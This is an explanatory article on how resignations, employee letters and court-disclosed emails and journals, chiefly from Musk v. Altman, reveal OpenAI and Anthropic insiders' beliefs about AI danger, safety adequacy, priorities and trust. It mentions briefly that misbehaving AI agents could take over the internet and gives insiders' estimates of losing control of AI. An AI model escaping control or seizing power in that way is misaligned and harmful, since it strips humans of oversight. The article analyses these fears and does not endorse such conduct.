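# Staff departures, employee letters and private messages as evidence of what AI developers believe

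## What insider behaviour can reveal about a developer's beliefs

Insider evidence is what outsiders can learn about a company from its current and former staff, such as who resigns and why, which letters staff sign, what they testify in court, and what executives wrote privately. It has become important in artificial intelligence because the leading developers say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building it. Journalists, regulators and investors therefore look to insiders for revealed beliefs, which are inferred from what people do or say in private rather than from what they announce.

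OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems, AI far more capable than people, as "potentially catastrophic". It added that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align them (make them reliably pursue what people intend) and control them. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called on developers to slow down, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Two months later, Anthropic sold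 shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Such warnings can be read as sincere or as advertising. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilisation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasted AI companies with the cigarette makers of 1953, who responded to unwelcome findings by calling for more research. On his account, AI companies instead fill the debate with future risks. It is also possible that people within a company disagree, in which case its official statement gives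 the view of whoever had final say over the wording.

Readers can't tell why someone gave a warning from its wording alone, because the same words can fit different motives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in public that AI could kill all humans. Observers widely described his post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of the share sale, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

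What people said before they had a commercial stake is more helpful evidence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointed out that Amodei was already debating the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, when he had no AI company and no job in technology, so marketing cannot explain his interest then. Alexander also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. So people hold this belief without being paid to. But Alexander is arguing against the theory that executives made the fear up, while Serazio claims only that the warnings help to sell the product, "intentional or not". Both can be right, because a person can be sincerely afraid and also profit from saying so.

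Insider evidence bears mainly on whether a belief is sincere, which can be established without deciding whether the belief is true. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book warning about superintelligence, argues that even if executives exploit talk of danger, that does not make their work harmless, and that one has to study the technology to find out. People who are sincerely frightened can also be wrong. Still, there is a reason to listen to insiders about AI, since the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted.

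### The two companies

OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board continued to control. That control allowed a few directors to dismiss Altman, by then chief executive, in November 2023. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission alongside its shareholders' returns. The Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft, but it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.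 Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the organisation. The two boards have nearly the same members. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the arrangement.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over safety. They included Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of its directors. In 2026 it had about 5,300 employees and OpenAI about 4,500. Because researchers move between the two companies, some of them can compare the two, and some of OpenAI's best-informed critics now work for its main competitor.

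### Four beliefs that are easy to run together

People cite insider evidence for at least four different conclusions. The danger belief is that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Hubinger expressed it in a post when he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The adequacy belief concerns whether the company's own safety work is good enough. Hubinger's view on this was negative. Nolan reported that he added in the same post that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

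The priority belief is about whether leaders put safety first, or speed, money or control. In a *New Yorker* passage that Alexander quotes, Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser from 2017, said that he proposed ways to avert an arms race between laboratories while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise money and win. The trust belief is about whether a particular leader is honest. OpenAI's board acted on such a belief in 2023 when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

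Evidence that insiders distrust a developer's leaders is often not evidence that they think AI is dangerous. If a nurse resigns because the hospital's director lied about the budget, her resignation doesn't show that she thinks medicine is dangerous. Likewise, a board member can distrust a chief executive while expecting AI to be harmless, and an engineer who thinks the bosses care only about money may regard talk of extinction as science fiction.

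Insiders' statements show that someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined its Foundation board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He also judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He therefore expressed a strong danger belief and a negative adequacy belief. Yet he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the board and the leadership took these issues, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. Quoting only his estimates as proof that OpenAI's leaders are reckless would attribute to him a claim he didn't make.

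Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in the same week and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Nolan reported him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but had become locked in a race. He was in effect accusing OpenAI's staff of lacking the belief that AI is dangerous, and Anthropic's of holding it and carrying on regardless. That difference is the most informative part of his account, and it is lost if both criticisms are recorded only as an insider calling the companies unsafe.

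Even on the danger belief alone, nobody can rank Hubinger, Christiano and Amodei by how worried they are, because their figures refer to different events. Hubinger's 10% is the chance that all humans die within ten years, and Christiano's 15% is the chance of a loss of control within three. Amodei's widely quoted 25%, which he gave to Axios in 2025, is the chance that things go "really, really badly".

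### Whose belief is "the company's belief"?

A company has no mind, so a phrase like "what Anthropic believes" has to refer to the beliefs of particular people. The chief executive is the obvious candidate because he writes under his own name and can act on what he thinks, but he also has the most reasons to choose his words carefully, and his senior colleagues may have different views. OpenAI has been pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human involvement (Fortune, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published warnings about the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

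The board is another candidate, and at OpenAI it has legal control. But Christiano's essay is a personal statement by one of eleven directors, and he sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment is also weak evidence that the other directors share his worries. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, but *OpenAI Report Card* offers a more mundane explanation. An agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add, by late October 2026, a director who served only the nonprofit, and it did so about six weeks early, during an uproar over safety. Since the Foundation had to appoint someone, only its choice of such an outspoken person reveals anything about the board, and a board that wanted to calm the uproar might have made the same choice.

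Safety staff are the best witnesses on the adequacy belief because they know most about whether the safety work is any good, but they are a skewed sample for the danger belief. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to apply for jobs preventing it, which is a selection effect. When Hubinger wrote that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, he may have meant his team, the research staff or all 5,300 employees. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and said he was speaking only for himself, claimed more specifically that senior employees are more concerned than junior ones. If he is right, the danger belief is strongest among the people with the most power over what gets built, and it cannot be dismissed as the anxiety of a specialist team. But this is one man's impression of his colleagues, and nobody has published a survey of either workforce that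 would test it, so we can mostly only guess what the majority believes.

Which of these groups matters depends on the belief in question. To learn whether a developer puts speed ahead of safety, one has to look at whoever sets the schedule. Even a hundred worried researchers who don't set it are weak evidence of what that person believes.

### How the evidence reaches the public

Departures become public mostly because the person leaving wants them to. Coxon announced his on X, where the announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. Others leave quietly, and outsiders learn of it from a changed job title or a reporter, if at all. The reasons a departing employee gives are therefore addressed to an audience, and they deserve to be weighed separately from the act of leaving.

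Most employee letters are meant to be public, though some internal ones leak. In 2024, for instance, current and former employees of several frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses in its treatment of whistleblowers. A letter can show that a view is common, which a single resignation cannot, but it tends to be vague because hundreds of people will only sign a text that none of them finds too strong. Some people who agree with a letter will also decide not to risk signing it. According to the same report, American whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private employees than for public ones, and private companies build most of these models.

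Private communications become public against somebody's wishes, or at least without their planning. Some are leaked, and others emerge in lawsuits, through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, or through depositions, which are sworn testimony taken before a trial. They are the insider evidence most likely to be candid, and internal documents have done much to expose other industries. But the people who make them public select them for their own purposes, as when a lawyer quotes the email that helps the client. Much of the evidence treated as private communication is also someone's memory of it. Hedley's account of Brockman, given to reporters years later, is a recollection of what someone else said in a conversation.

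### How far an event should move an outsider

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way of keeping these considerations in order. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The prior odds are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, as judged before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

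Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of a company's safety team would resign in protest within a given year with probability 0.6 if its leaders rank speed above safety and 0.2 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so a resignation triples the odds that they rank speed first. Someone who started at even odds moves to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 1 to 3, or 25%. Two reasonable people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the company.

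A year without such a resignation is also evidence. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4 / 0.8, or one half, so even odds fall to 1 to 2, about 33%. A second protest of the same strength would multiply the odds by 3 again, taking someone who began at even odds to 90%, but only if it was independent of the first. If one colleague leaves because another did, the second departure adds much less evidence.

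Most arguments over insider evidence are about how likely the same behaviour would be if the developer didn't believe AI was dangerous. People quit over pay, exhaustion, a quarrel or a better offer, and in a company of several thousand somebody is nearly always leaving, so a lone resignation may be about as likely whether or not the company believes in the danger. Continuing to build AI is likewise weak evidence that developers don't believe in the danger, though it is often cited as such. Marks said that companies which do believe in it carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei argues that if his company abstained, it would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. If those are their real reasons, even bad ones, companies would build AI whether or not they believed it was dangerous.

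### Five questions for each case

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real event, but one can ask about the circumstances that raise or lower them. The same five questions about these circumstances apply to every case that follows.

1. What did the act cost? Coxon said that he left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his equity would have vested, that is, before the shares became his to keep, as Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported. People seldom give up money for a view they don't hold, which is why courts give extra credit to a statement against interest, one that costs the speaker something. Cost is a sign of conviction, though, and a person can be convinced of a grievance as firmly as of a danger.

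2. What did it gain? Money is the easiest gain to see. Coxon argued that having left he no longer stood to benefit from a higher valuation for Anthropic. There are also reputation, a position at a rival, leverage in a lawsuit and public attention, which is worth a good deal to anyone with a cause.

3. Who was the audience? Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private, a remark that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted. If so, their public warnings understate the danger belief. Other audiences distort in other directions. Anthropic's share-sale filing devoted 94 pages to risks, among them a catastrophic AI event too large to insure, but companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and would do so whatever their leaders thought. Private messages have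 readers too, and a founder writing to a donor usually wants something.

4. What was left out? *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) sets out why employees may censor themselves even before an outside reviewer: they share in the financial rewards of a launch, they have signed confidentiality agreements, and they worry about the law. Some departing staff have also faced non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which they promise not to criticise the company. A mild farewell note may therefore reflect a mild opinion or a strict contract.

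5. Who confirmed it? Hubinger and Marks backed parts of Coxon's account while still employed at Anthropic, which makes it hard to put the account down to one unhappy employee. They share his former employer and his field, so they are not fully independent of him. A Pentagon official, Constantin reported, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", but that was a judgement on whether AI is dangerous, and the official was in no position to deny that Anthropic's staff think it is. The most valuable confirmation comes from someone who knows the facts and would have preferred them to be otherwise.

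## The OpenAI founders' emails and journal disclosed in Musk v. Altman

Most of what outsiders have read of OpenAI's early private correspondence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. Both sides published emails, text messages and pages of Brockman's journal, most of them from 2015 to 2018. Altman, Musk, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote nearly all of this material years before ChatGPT, so it is an obvious place to look for what they believed before they had a product to sell.

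### How the lawsuit made the documents public

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had induced him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to undo the conversion, remove both men from their posts and direct any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that donors generally can't sue a charity for changing course. A donor can get around that rule by proving that somebody lied to him when he gave the money. Musk's lawyers therefore needed evidence of what the founders had privately intended, and discovery entitled them to look for it.

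OpenAI responded to the first suit five days later with *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), which published emails to show that Musk had known the company would need a for-profit arm. In December 2024, it published many more in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, puts the emails from the court files and OpenAI's posts in one sequence and marks the source of each.

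Brockman's journal entries became public later, in January 2026, when newly unsealed court filings disclosed them along with his deposition about them (Swift, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, 2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that on January 15 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss Musk's fraud claim and sent the case to a jury, citing a private note of Brockman's among other evidence.

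The trial opened in Oakland in late April. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the case ended on a question of timing, the court never decided whether anyone had deceived Musk. It also made no finding about what the founders thought about AI, which has to be judged from the documents.

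### Altman's proposals to Musk, 2015

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and he promised to support all regulation "aggressively". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

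This is evidence for the danger belief, because people don't usually ask whether humanity can be stopped from building something they think is harmless. It is also an early version of the argument AI executives still give for carrying on. But Altman did not describe the danger, so he could have meant machines escaping control, Google acquiring too much power, or both.

Altman sent a fuller plan on June 24. The laboratory would create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". The technology would be used for the good of the world, and a board of Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman would decide how to do that when it wasn't obvious. In May he had imagined paying researchers like startup employees if the project worked, but he now proposed giving them shares in Y Combinator's companies, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they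 build". This counts in favour of the priority belief, because he had seen that money could distort the researchers' judgement and had looked for a way to prevent it.

In the same email, Altman discussed a public letter about regulation that he and Musk had been planning. He advised waiting until the laboratory was under way, then releasing the letter with a message to the effect that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk answered the email, "Agree on all". Altman was proposing to start the laboratory before asking for rules, and to present something he had already planned as a new thought. The order is defensible, because a call for limits carries more weight from someone they would bind, but the proposal still counts a little against him on the trust belief.

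In November Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. This is better evidence of concern than a general remark about safety, because a rule can constrain the people who make it. But it would have constrained the founders little at the time, because Altman, Musk and Sutskever were to be the first three directors and would choose the other two.

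### Sutskever on becoming less open, January 2016

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to spread AI technology widely. Within weeks, someone whose name is redacted in the published version wrote to Musk that giving AI away might increase the risk to the world, and linked to an essay that argued this. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Less than an hour later, on January 2, 2016, Sutskever replied to all of them.

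Sutskever explained that the essay was about a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves so abruptly that nobody has time to react. He argued that if this happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk's whole reply was "Yup".

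The email is good evidence that Sutskever held the danger belief. He accepted an argument about catastrophe as a reason to change what the company would do, and he was writing to colleagues he did not need to recruit. The email is also relevant to the trust belief, since Musk and Altman had been praising openness in interviews. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". OpenAI quoted the email in the text of its March 2024 post to prove that Musk had agreed to secrecy, but ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

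TheWrap's reading goes too far, though, because the founders did not hide their intention to become less open. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk the answers he proposed to give a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine. He had written that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. This was Sutskever's position, except that Brockman left out the part about hiring. So the founders were willing to give their safety reason in public but kept the self-interested one private, as most employers would.

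### The quarrel over control, 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that they needed far more money than they could raise from donors. On July 12 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He thought that if somebody found the right algorithm, there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment in as little as four years. He also expected AI to solve robotics completely within three years, which it did not. His forecasts were poor, but they explain why the argument that followed became so heated, since the people in it thought they might be deciding who would own the most powerful technology in history.

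Musk and the others agreed that they should next create some kind of for-profit company, but then disagreed about who would control it. Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, told Musk on August 28 that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable point was that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and said the two should go and start a company. On September 13 he wrote to Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, according to OpenAI's December 2024 account.

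On September 20 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he now intended. They said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", that all of them feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and that it would be foolish to build a structure that let Musk do so instead. They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions" and had not told Musk and Altman the whole truth.

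This document bears on more of the four beliefs than any other in the case. On the danger belief, it shows fear that a single person would control AGI. That is different from fearing that AI will escape everyone's control, and someone could have one fear and think the other absurd. The document also contains two colleagues' doubt about Altman's honesty, six years before Sutskever joined the board's vote to dismiss him.

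The strongest evidence in the email concerns the priority belief. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to the people they were negotiating with that money had influenced a decision about who would control AGI, which was a statement against interest. They also disavowed that motive, so the email is evidence both that money had swayed them and that they thought it shouldn't.

Nine minutes after Sutskever and Brockman's email arrived, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Sutskever and Brockman had risked the support of their largest donor, so it is hard to dismiss what they wrote as an attempt to win favor. But they also gained by refusing Musk, because they kept a share of the control he wanted.

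### Brockman's journal

Brockman wrote about the same negotiations in a private journal. In the entry that received the most attention, he called this the only chance "to get out from Elon", wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Roytburg reported that Brockman also thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". Sherwood News dated the entry to August 2018, but other reports place it in 2017, which must be right because Musk had left the board by August 2018 and there were no terms left to accept.

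At the trial, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then questioned him about the journal entry. Brockman replied that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The entry bears on the priority belief, or more exactly on Brockman's own priorities. He wasn't writing to impress a reader, so there is little doubt that he wanted to be very rich. But the entry doesn't show what he would give up for a billion dollars, and he might have asked the question in his journal even if he put the mission first. The "Honest Thoughts" email is stronger evidence on this point because in it Brockman and Sutskever connected the money to a decision. OpenAI had published that email more than a year before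 the journal came out, but newspapers quoted it much less.

The entries from November 2017 concern honesty, and they did OpenAI more harm in court. By then the talks on a for-profit company had collapsed. Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, and they were deciding how to answer. In *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026), OpenAI accused Musk of picking misleading snippets and printed several of them beside longer passages from Brockman's notes. The longer passages help OpenAI more with some snippets than with others.

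The disclosed documents help most with a phone call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers had told the court that he insisted that OpenAI remain an essentially "philanthropic endeavor". In Brockman's notes of the call, Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to something that was philanthropic in essence but legally a company. The lawyers quoted the words about philanthropy but left out those about the transition. OpenAI's complaint about this quotation is justified because the missing words change the meaning.

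The longer notes help much less with a line about what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's conclusion, after a breakfast with Sutskever, that "we truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). The notes add that the route to one wasn't clear and that Sutskever had said he could be happy in a nonprofit. That makes the preference look less like a plot, but the two men still preferred a for-profit company. In September, Zilis had told Musk that both would like to continue with the nonprofit. They may have changed their minds in the six weeks between, or they may have told Musk what he wanted to hear.

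In the most damaging snippet, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a company three months later "then it was a lie". The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that he had called his public commitment to the nonprofit mission "a lie", but his statement was conditional. Read that way, he was warning himself against a promise he might break. OpenAI says this is why he and Sutskever never made the promise.

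Yet the longer passage that OpenAI published also contains lines unfavorable to it. "The true answer is that we want him out", Brockman wrote of Musk. Imagining the fight that a conversion would provoke, he predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He was describing a future that might not happen, but "correctly" is hard to read as anything except an admission that they were keeping a wish from Musk. OpenAI answers that they had shared the wish with Musk and his staff. On the trust belief, the entry therefore counts against Brockman, though less than the headlines suggested.

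Brockman also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In the notes this is a reason for not going ahead, though Musk's lawyers offered it as a sign of guilty knowledge. Under cross-examination Brockman explained that he had been thinking of voting Musk off the board, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, an anonymously reposted report. Musk left of his own accord in February 2018, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm the next year.

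OpenAI also quoted the journal selectively. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI did not address the lines about getting out from Musk and reaching $1 billion in its reply. In its commentary, OpenAI also quoted sentences from the November 6 entry that are missing from the longer passages it printed. Because the filing and the reply contain selections made by opponents, the disagreement between them is useful mainly where both quoted the same lines.

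### Was the founders' early fear sincere?

Altman wrote his first email to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI had a name, an employee or a customer. If Alexander's argument about Amodei's early fears also applies here, Altman must have meant what he wrote, because he had no product to advertise.

The argument is weaker for Altman because he was seeking Musk's support for the laboratory. Musk was rich, famous and already warning the public about AI. In June Altman told him that even his public support would be "really helpful for recruiting". An email that began by saying AI could not be stopped and then raised the threat of Google was well suited to persuade him.

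How strongly the email's opening indicates fear depends on its recipient, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose Altman would have opened the email this way with probability 0.5 if he was frightened. If he wasn't frightened and was writing to someone who thought such fears silly, he would hardly ever have done so, perhaps with probability 0.05, and the likelihood ratio would be 10. But he was writing to Musk, and if he wasn't frightened but wanted Musk's backing, he might well have opened it the same way, say with probability 0.25. That lowers the ratio to 2, so the email would still be evidence of fear, but weak evidence.

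The founders also wrote openly to one another about the practical advantages of a noble mission. On December 8, 2015, Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. In the draft, the founders acknowledged that the pay was low and hoped the goal would matter more to the best researchers. Three days later, Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and that the recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. He raised their pay anyway. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

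The founders also cited their fears in arguments about control. Altman cited Google's lead to justify starting a laboratory, and Musk cited it to justify folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Brockman and Sutskever cited the danger of a dictator to justify refusing Musk. Each of them feared AGI in the wrong hands and made a proposal that would leave it with people he preferred, often himself.

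None of this proves that the fear was fake. Distinguishing sincere fear from fear expressed for advantage requires messages in which the writer gained little by expressing it or stood to lose something, and there are a few. In February 2016, in an exchange about salaries, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Brockman already worked for the cause and needed no persuading. During the September 2017 call about corporate forms, Sutskever suggested defining the new company's mission as minimising existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Within about a week of that call, he was also prepared to lose OpenAI's main donor over who would control AGI.

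This is good evidence that Sutskever believed AI was dangerous and fairly good evidence that Musk did, but it doesn't settle whether Altman did. Every surviving email in which Altman expresses the fear went to Musk, whose help he wanted. That is because Musk was the one who sued. Altman may have written the same things to friends who had nothing to offer him, but no lawyer in this case had reason to publish them.

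The documents contain very little evidence about the adequacy belief. In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Musk had just threatened to withdraw, so this was close to a sales pitch. If Brockman meant it, he was badly wrong, since in 2026 Paul Christiano still judged the whole industry to be off track.

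### What the lawyers, the judge and the founders kept out

Musk's legal theory determined much of what the public read. His lawyers had to show broken promises and personal enrichment, so they looked for passages about money and honesty. A page on which Brockman worried about AI killing people would not have helped their case, and might have made him more sympathetic to the jury. The published entries therefore don't show that he had no such worries.

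OpenAI chose its documents with the opposite aim. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* marks which messages came from the company's posts. In these, Musk said in November 2015 that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, demanded initial control, and predicted in December 2018 that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering without drastic change. Several of the messages have passages blacked out.

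The judge narrowed the record further. When Molo asked her what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, could discuss as a witness, she replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. That was reasonable in a dispute over a donation, but it means that the one time OpenAI's leaders had to answer questions under oath about their early motives, the trial did not inquire into the belief that AI is dangerous. Questions about honesty were allowed. Molo began his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Witnesses also testified about Altman's dismissal in 2023.

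Reporters saw a message from Musk that the judge kept from the jury. Two days before the trial, Musk asked Brockman whether he was interested in a settlement. When Brockman suggested dropping the claims, Musk wrote that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The Next Web attributed the exclusion to the rule against using settlement talks as evidence, while Local News Matters reported that the judge thought OpenAI should have raised the message while Musk was on the stand.

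Some important conversations are missing from the written record. Roytburg reported that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, critical discussions took place at the Burning Man festival in 2017. People's memories are the only source for those discussions. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

### Musk as a witness against a rival

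Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI has argued throughout that he sued to slow down a competitor. Musk describes his motive differently. When Altman texted him in February 2023 that his public attacks hurt, Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

OpenAI's lawyers challenged Musk's portrayal of himself in cross-examination. Although he fears that commercial AI endangers civilisation, he had built a commercial AI company, xAI, which he had valued at $250 billion in a merger that February. When the lawyers pressed him about xAI, he acknowledged that it had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, as The Next Web reported. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) judged that his three days of testimony cast some doubt on his version of events.

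Brockman had raised a similar doubt in his journal in November 2017. He noted that Musk wasn't going to risk his personal fortune for OpenAI or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, "then why not?" Brockman was inferring a belief from what Musk would and wouldn't give up, as outsiders now do with Brockman. The inference is only moderately strong, because Musk had already given tens of millions of dollars without receiving any shares, and a person can believe in a danger without staking everything he owns on averting it. Musk's founding of xAI is similarly ambiguous, because somebody who feared AGI in the wrong hands might well want to build it himself. It does undercut his complaint that OpenAI went wrong by seeking profit, since he has done the same.

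The rivalry is a good reason to distrust Musk's choice of exhibits and his testimony about what he understood in 2017, but not the emails themselves, which he and the others wrote before xAI existed.

### Suits that may disclose more

Another of Musk's cases won't add much to this evidence soon, because in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

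California's suit against OpenAI is a more promising source of evidence. The state sued in November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. If the case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers will want to know what staff and executives thought of those safeguards at the time. That is the adequacy belief, about which Musk's case produced almost no evidence. The documents would also date from a period when OpenAI had powerful models and a lot of money at stake. Unlike Musk, California doesn't compete with OpenAI, but it too will choose the exhibits that help it win. A settlement could keep most of the documents private, and even without one the wait may be long, since nearly two years passed between Musk's first complaint and the unsealing of Brockman's journal.

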